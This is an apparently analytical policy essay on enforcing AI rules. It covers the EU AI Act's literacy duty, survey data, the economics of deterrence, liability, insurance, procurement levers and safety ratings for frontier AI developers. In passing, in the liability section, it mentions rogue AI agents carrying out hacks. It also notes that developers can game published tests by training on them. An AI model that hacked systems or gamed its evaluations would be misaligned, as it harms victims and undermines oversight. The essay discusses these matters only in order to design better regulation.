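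For 18 months, no regulator could enforce the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. National market surveillance authorities gained the power to do so on 3 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has no enforcement role, according to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*. Private parties could already go to court before then, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*. Cabral (2025) noted a larger gap: the Act set no fine for breaching Article 4, which left authorities only their non-financial powers.

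The amending law that postponed the high-risk rules also softened the AI literacy duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Previously, an authority could have argued that a firm's training left its staff below a sufficient level, but that argument is now much harder to make against a firm that has chosen a reasonable course. According to Interface's brief, firms should still be prepared to explain their choice.

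The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the burden on small companies among its reasons and argues that AI literacy "should be a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". That is sensible for some training, since a firm gains when its staff write better prompts and catch invented facts. It gains less from teaching a recruiter to notice when hiring software marks down older applicants. Interface warns that corporate training often puts productivity and the use of tools first, as one would expect from these incentives. The stronger requirement, that a competent person oversee each high-risk system, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

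The amendment did make governments responsible for more of the teaching. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must recommend common objectives. For the bakery, this is probably better than a vague duty to reach a sufficient level.

Firms that ignore Article 4 still take a risk. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It advises firms to keep records of their training. Article 4 may therefore matter most in a lawsuit after something has gone wrong.

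### What firms did after the duty began

The best before-and-after figures come from Germany. Bitkom, a trade association for digital companies, surveyed about 600 firms with at least 20 employees in mid-2024 and again in mid-2025. The table combines figures from Bitkom's *Jedes zweite Unternehmen ermöglicht KI-Fortbildungen* (2024) and *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

| Who gets AI training | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
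|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5% | 8% |
| Most staff | 16% | 21% |
| Selected staff | 28% | 25% |
| Nobody | 48% | 43% |

The share of firms training all or most of their staff rose from 21% to 29%, which is probably a real change. The 5-point fall in firms that train nobody could be due to chance in samples of this size. The surveys also don't show that Article 4 caused any of the change. Over the same year, the share of German firms using AI rose from 20% to 36%, and a firm that has just bought an AI system has its own reasons to train people. The 43% includes firms that don't use AI, so it doesn't measure how many firms are breaking the law.

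More worryingly, only 24% of firms in the 2025 survey expected the AI Act to affect them, although 36% were using AI and Article 4 applied to all of them. So at least a third of the firms using AI had not worked out that the Act covered them, about six months after the duty began. Some were still checking, and 11% of all firms had not looked at the Act at all. Firms are unlikely to comply with a law they don't think applies to them, and a simple information campaign could close this gap.

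Surveys of employers may also make their AI training look better than it is. In Bitkom's *Ein Fünftel wurde im Job zu KI geschult* (2025), a survey of workers, 20% said their employer had trained them in AI, and 70% said they had been offered nothing. In Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025*, a survey of firms, 83% of those using AI let staff take AI training. But 94% of the firms offering it relied at least partly on informal learning, such as self-study or tips from colleagues, and only 37% brought in an outside trainer.

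None of these figures measures whether anyone learned anything. The Commission's guidance doesn't require firms to measure what their employees know, and firms would have trouble doing it well. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that researchers had built the existing validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general population. Nobody seems to have measured whether trained staff catch more errors or report more incidents, so Interface sensibly wants a reliable test before anyone issues certificates.

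### Guidance, shared tools and trained officials

Regulators can also teach firms directly. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its second guide to the duty, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), months before enforcement began. In Germany, about 100 AI trainers advise small and medium-sized firms for free through a network of support centres. This is probably more useful to a small firm than another guide, because a trainer can look at the system the firm uses.

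Britain has no general training duty and relies on voluntary courses. The government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, with partners including Google, Microsoft and IBM. Industry develops the short courses on the government's free online hub, and a public benchmark sets out what they should cover. Companies that sell AI have a reason to teach people to use more of it, so the benchmark's section on responsible use matters. The usual measure of success for such programmes is enrolment. Elements of AI, a free Finnish course, has had more than two million enrolments, which shows that many people are curious about AI but not that they use it more safely.

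AI safety institutes teach a smaller and more expert audience than seat-belt campaigns do. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes many of its evaluation tools so that other researchers can build on them. One of these, Inspect, lets a tester set tasks for a model, run them and score the results. A company's engineers can use shared code to run the same test as the institute and see where their result differs, which they couldn't do with a written standard that only says to test thoroughly. Inspect's use by evaluators abroad is decent evidence that it spreads skills, but there is no comparable evidence on whether it has made any model safer. Inspect also can't make a company more willing to test.

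Officials get the least attention, although institutes are well placed to teach them. The British institute briefs policymakers at home and in allied governments, and member states compared their experience of AI literacy and market surveillance at an AI Board meeting in November 2026, as Uuk reports. Article 4 covers only people who operate AI for an organisation, so it doesn't cover an inspector who judges other people's hiring software unless she also uses AI in her own job.

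Nobody has published a measure of whether training makes officials better at judging AI, but it wouldn't be hard to get one. An institute could give a regulator's staff 50 old incident reports, a few of them serious, and count how many of the serious ones they pick out before and after a course. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would be a good one to include.

### Substitute, preparation or support

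The seat-belt evidence does not support using education in place of binding rules. Belts were a favourable case for education because the advice was simple and the person who followed it got most of the benefit, but most people still ignored it until the law changed. The EU's experience doesn't support the idea either, because Article 4 was itself a legal duty and its effect on training is unclear.

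Education works much better when it prepares firms for a legal duty. The German firms that hadn't realised the Act covered them needed that information before a penalty could do any good. The seat-belt campaigns suggest that firms need to know what the law requires of them, when it starts and who will check. General lessons about the risks of AI are more like the early seat-belt advertisements.

It is harder to say whether education builds public support for rules. American regulators learned in the 1970s that a rule can work and still fail politically. They required 1974 cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the front belts were fastened. One study found that 59% of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with 28% in the previous year's cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. Many drivers disconnected the device, and Congress soon banned regulators from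 requiring it. The Transportation Research Board partly blames a public that was "largely unprepared", though it also criticises the intrusive design and the lack of proper trials.

State belt laws also began with little support. In a 1984 survey cited by ABC 17 News, 65% of Americans opposed compulsory belts, but by the late 1990s, 86% supported the laws. Most of that change came after the states had legislated, so people may have learned to accept the rule by living with it. A government that waits to regulate AI until the public is educated could wait a long time for support that the rule itself might have created. People can also learn from events. Uuk cites voter surveys in which worries about AI and data centres helped Democrats win Congress in November 2026, after months of publicised incidents.

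The EU's postponement has given it a second chance to teach companies about the AI Act before the high-risk rules start. If the teaching is working, Bitkom's yearly survey should show a rise in the share of AI-using firms that know the Act applies to them well before then.

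## What makes compliance pay for a firm

A firm that knows what a rule requires may still find it cheaper to break the rule. Its choice depends on what it saves, how likely an authority is to catch it, and what it loses if caught. For the largest AI developers, many of the fines in current laws are too small to affect that choice, however good the detection is. Losing a market for a few months is a much stronger threat. AI safety institutes can't impose either penalty, but they can make a breach easier to find. They can also give courts, insurers and customers a way to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

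### The deterrence model

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a firm complies with a rule when

*p × L > S*

- *S* is what the firm saves by not complying, such as the cost of a safety test and of the delay it causes.
- *p* is the chance that an authority discovers the breach, proves it and imposes a penalty.
- *L* is everything the firm then loses, including the fine, lost sales, legal costs and damage to its reputation.

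*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this model to India's data protection law with illustrative numbers. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. Failing to protect data could cost it 2.5 billion rupees for the maximum fine and another 1 billion in lost reputation. If there is a 15% chance that a data breach happens and the regulator punishes it, ignoring the law costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times the cost of complying. Compliance pays as long as that chance is above 2.9%. The fine is therefore large enough, and the incentive to comply depends on whether the regulator has the staff to find breaches.

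That conclusion doesn't apply to frontier AI, where a company may save far more by breaking a rule than it would pay under the maximum fine.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and would save $400 million by skipping a safety test that delays a launch by a month. The saving includes the business it would otherwise lose to rivals during the delay.

| Penalty if caught | Loss | Chance of being caught that makes compliance pay |
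|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | Above 27% |
| Single fine of $1 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| $250,000 a day for a year | About $91 million | None is high enough |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | None is high enough |
| Six months without a market that brings in 20% of revenue | $5 billion | Above 8% |

The 3% fine is the EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models. If the European Commission imposed a third of that, or $500 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 80% for compliance to pay.

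The $1 million fine is California's maximum for each violation. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025), a copy of the law. Even if the developer were fined the maximum every time, it would have to commit more than 400 violations before the fines exceeded its saving.

The $250,000 daily fine is hypothetical, but the $1 million a day comes from the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Even at that rate, the fine for a single violation lasting a year would be less than this developer had saved.

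The last row may overstate the developer's loss. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend one for six months by renewing a 90-day order. But the secretary would have to lift the order once the model no longer posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the developer could return to the market early by fixing the problem. The $5 billion is also revenue, not profit. If the developer kept half as profit, the loss would be $2.5 billion and the threshold 16%.

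Even so, companies seem to take such orders seriously. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers, not just the foreign ones, to avoid any risk of non-compliance, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

An institute that cannot impose fines can still change the result of this calculation. Suppose the European Commission has a one in ten chance of discovering the skipped test on its own. The expected cost of the maximum fine is then $150 million, and the developer skips the test. If an institute's testers raise the chance to three in ten, the expected cost rises to $450 million, and the developer does the test. This works only if the institute's findings reach the authority that can impose the fine, and only if the fine is large. Under a $1 million cap, no amount of testing by the institute would change the developer's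 decision.

Regulators can keep fines from losing their force as companies grow by tying them to revenue, as the EU does. Anthropic proposed the same for the United States in June 2026, with penalties that rise for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

### What the model leaves out

The developer has to guess *p* and may guess too high, because three things must happen before it pays a fine. If the authority has a 60% chance of noticing a breach, a 70% chance of then proving it and a 60% chance of then imposing a fine, the overall chance is 25%, just under the 27% needed in the example. Fines also arrive late. If the developer values money a year from now at about 10% less than money today, a $1.5 billion fine four years away counts as about $1 billion today, and the threshold rises to 39%.

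The model also treats a company as one person. In practice, an executive may earn a bonus for launching on time and leave before shareholders pay the fine.

Reputation can matter more than the fine. If news of the skipped test drove away customers worth 2% of the developer's annual revenue, it would lose $1 billion on top of the fine, and even a $1 million fine would deter it if the chance of exposure was above 40%. But customers can react only to what they hear about, and California keeps incident reports confidential. Many firms also obey the law out of habit or conviction, without calculating, so the model is most useful for predicting what happens when obeying becomes expensive.

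### Liability to victims

If an AI system injures people or damages their property, the victims may be able to sue for compensation. This compensation can be far larger than the fines in state law, and victims have their own reasons to look for the cause. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

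It is unclear how existing law applies. Eastland explains that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who deployed the model. Legal experts also doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to spend $400 million to avoid a lawsuit.

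Several proposals in Congress would make the law clearer. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The senators behind this push argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats are preparing more bills on company liability, which may follow in January (EconoTimes 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

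Even a clear law would not fully deter a company that could never pay for the damage it caused. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a $400 million test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident causing $600 billion in damage. The test would prevent $600 million in expected harm, so it is worth running. But a developer worth $300 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $300 million, and it would still skip the test.

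Institutes can help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI firms. A judge applying that duty would need something to compare a developer's conduct with. If an institute had published a two-day test for dangerous help with biology, a developer that skipped it would struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. The US testing centre still publishes methods, so it could do this now.

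### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would help ensure that victims get paid. But an insured firm bears less of the cost of an accident and so has less reason to prevent one, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.

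Insurers can make clients more careful by charging careless ones more, requiring clients to pay part of each loss, inspecting their work, and refusing cover to those who ignore safety practices. According to Trout, some insurers have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation, while others have underpriced their policies to win business or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers put little pressure on companies to prevent those. Many of the feared accidents with frontier models are of this kind.

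Lower premiums alone would probably not persuade the developer in the example to run the test. Suppose it has $10 billion of cover, and the test would reduce the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%. Expected yearly claims, and so roughly the premium, would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer would give up $400 million to save about $50 million a year. The insurer would have much more influence if the law barred developers from operating without cover, because it could then refuse to insure one that skipped the test.

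Trout recommends a mandate of this kind for catastrophic risks only. It would ideally lead to a single specialised insurer that the major developers own jointly, and would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety, since they would all share the losses. Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer on its own.

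Insurers normally set prices using records of past accidents, but few such records exist for frontier AI. An institute's tests could partly make up for this by showing which models are easiest to misuse, although insurers cannot learn from any test how often a catastrophe will happen.

### Government contracts and access to chips

A government that buys AI can ask for evidence of safety before it signs a contract. The supplier then has to show that it complied, so the buyer mostly avoids the problem of detecting violations. In CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*, Diana Kelley, a security executive, says that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's "gain teeth" once buyers, auditors and insurers start to expect them.

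Firms may already comply with government requests to keep the government as a customer. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June 2026 because the government asked, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. OpenAI faced no fine for refusing. It may have wanted to keep the government's business, but it may also have feared regulation or thought the request reasonable.

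Governments can also use their buying power for purposes that have little to do with testing. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged defence contractors to verify that they didn't use its models in government work, and Anthropic sued. A purchasing rule would be harder to abuse if it named the required tests in advance and an independent institute reported the results.

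The state's buying power is also limited by how much it buys. The developer in the example would give up $400 million only if the contracts at stake earned it at least that much profit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stronger condition, under which only developers that accept oversight would get the newest AI chips in large quantities. Every frontier developer needs those chips, so the condition would amount to a licence. An institute could then confirm that a developer had met the conditions before the developer received more chips.

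### Personal liability for executives

Personal penalties affect the people who make the decision, whereas shareholders pay the company's fines. This difference can matter under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose the commerce secretary suspends the example developer's launch for 30 days, which would cost it $400 million, and its chief executive considers launching anyway. The fine for defying the order is at most $10 million a day, or $300 million over the 30 days, so defiance would save the company at least $100 million even if the government were certain to notice.

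But the bill also lets a court order the company to stop, and its prison terms apply to anyone who wilfully directs a breach. A company can't go to prison in its chief executive's place, so the threat of prison probably adds more deterrence than the fine does.

A penalty for wilful breaches can also encourage executives not to ask questions. An institute can make ignorance a less convincing defence by sending serious findings to a named executive and recording when it sent them.

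### Protection for firms that follow a standard

A law can also reward compliance directly by protecting firms that follow an approved standard. The EU does this with its harmonised standards, and California offers weaker protection through voluntary audits.

Suppose the developer faces a 20% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and following the standard would reduce that to 5%. That cuts its expected losses by $150 million, so complying costs a net $250 million instead of $400 million. Compliance then pays if the chance of a 3% fine is above about 17%, rather than 27%.

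The FRONTIER Act gives this kind of protection to its private verifiers. A verifier that follows the government's regulations and guidance can't be guilty of wilful misconduct, so victims couldn't sue it. It can also keep its licence after a developer's safeguards fail if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This second rule is a good incentive because it makes giving a written warning the verifier's safest option.

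A weak standard could protect careless firms from liability to the people they hurt. An institute that keeps finding new ways around safeguards is well placed to notice when a standard has become too easy to meet. The protection should therefore expire unless someone with that knowledge renews it.

### What crash-test ratings did to car design

Published ratings can reward firms for safety without any legal penalty. The best evidence comes from cars. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group that insurers fund, began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that overlapped only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side. The test imitates hitting a tree or a pole, and the impact misses most of the structure that usually absorbs a crash.

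IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that only about 10% of the vehicles first tested for small overlap front crashes earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Manufacturers responded by redesigning their cars. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* counted 97 vehicles with structural changes from 13 manufacturers, and nearly three-quarters of them earned a good rating after the changes.

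Some manufacturers had improved only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating (CollisionWeek's *Vehicles with Good Driver-Side Crash Protection May Leave Passengers at Risk* (2016)). Ford reinforced the driver's side of its 2017 Escape but not the passenger's, and the institute rated the car poor when it tested the passenger side (The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018)). After the institute started rating passenger-side protection, manufacturers improved it, and nearly every vehicle now earns a good rating on both sides.

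The neglected passenger side is unusually good evidence that the ratings changed the designs, because general progress in engineering would probably have improved both sides together. It also shows how narrowly companies may respond to a test. AI developers can train their models on published tests, so institutes should keep some of their questions secret and change them often.

The safety gains are probably real. According to IIHS, a driver in a car rated good on this test is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. Some of that difference could reflect who buys which cars. Researchers have found similar patterns for Euro NCAP, the European rating programme. One study reviewed in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* found that better-rated cars had a lower risk of severe or fatal injuries, but not of minor ones. SWOV's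 *Safe passenger cars* cautions that the programme's overall effect is hard to measure, partly because all cars have become safer over the same decades.

Carmakers were initially very hostile to Euro NCAP, but several later used their star ratings in advertisements, according to the European Commission. AI developers might likewise advertise security ratings, since businesses have good reason to prefer a model that attackers can't easily hijack. Developers have less to gain from a good rating on biological weapons risk, because that test protects people other than the customer. Ratings for such risks would influence developers more if insurers or government buyers relied on them. An institute also has to be free to publish low ratings, which the US centre apparently can't do for the leading American models.

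### Do large penalties encourage concealment?

A large fine gives a company a reason to hide what it has done. Suppose a developer has skipped a required test and must decide whether to confess. If it confesses, it pays the full $1.5 billion fine. If it says nothing and has a 30% chance of being caught, it pays $450 million on average, so it stays silent.

The usual remedy is a smaller fine for companies that report themselves. This fine must be below $450 million, or silence will still be cheaper, and above $400 million, or the developer can save money by skipping the test and confessing. If the chance of being caught rises to 60%, silence costs an expected $900 million, and any reduced fine between $400 million and $900 million will work. Better detection therefore gives regulators more room to be lenient. If the chance of being caught is below 27%, no reduced fine can both encourage companies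 to report themselves and deter them from skipping the test.

These limits apply to deliberate breaches. A company that has an accident despite following the rules hasn't saved any money, so the law could waive the fine if the company reports the accident promptly, and keep a heavy fine for concealment. The Trump administration's AI task force has so far relied on threats. Eastland reports that on 9 October, after Anthropic had disclosed a breach, the task force declared that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". It didn't specify the consequences, so a company can't tell whether it would be better off reporting a breach or staying silent.

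Concealing wrongdoing is also riskier for a firm when its employees may report it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) concludes that protecting whistleblowers from retaliation could make them significantly more likely to come forward. It also warns that introducing very high penalties and rewards all at once could make AI companies resist other measures, such as audits, and suggests that expanding a programme gradually may work better.

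### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. If lawyers, testers and auditors cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for the developer in the example but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Large developers can therefore gain from rules they complain about.

Sacks made this objection to the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. He has a point, because a fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The revenue threshold in the three state laws largely avoids this problem.

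Liability, the alternative Sacks prefers, applies to companies of every size, but it deters small ones least because a start-up with few assets has little to lose from a huge claim. Exempting a small company with a dangerous model from every other duty would therefore be a mistake.

The size of the fine also matters. The EU's lower maximum for small companies doesn't extend to developers of general-purpose models, so one with annual revenue of €30 million could in theory owe €15 million, half its revenue. The threat of a fine is already strong for such a company, and free testing by an institute would probably do more to help it comply than a larger penalty would.
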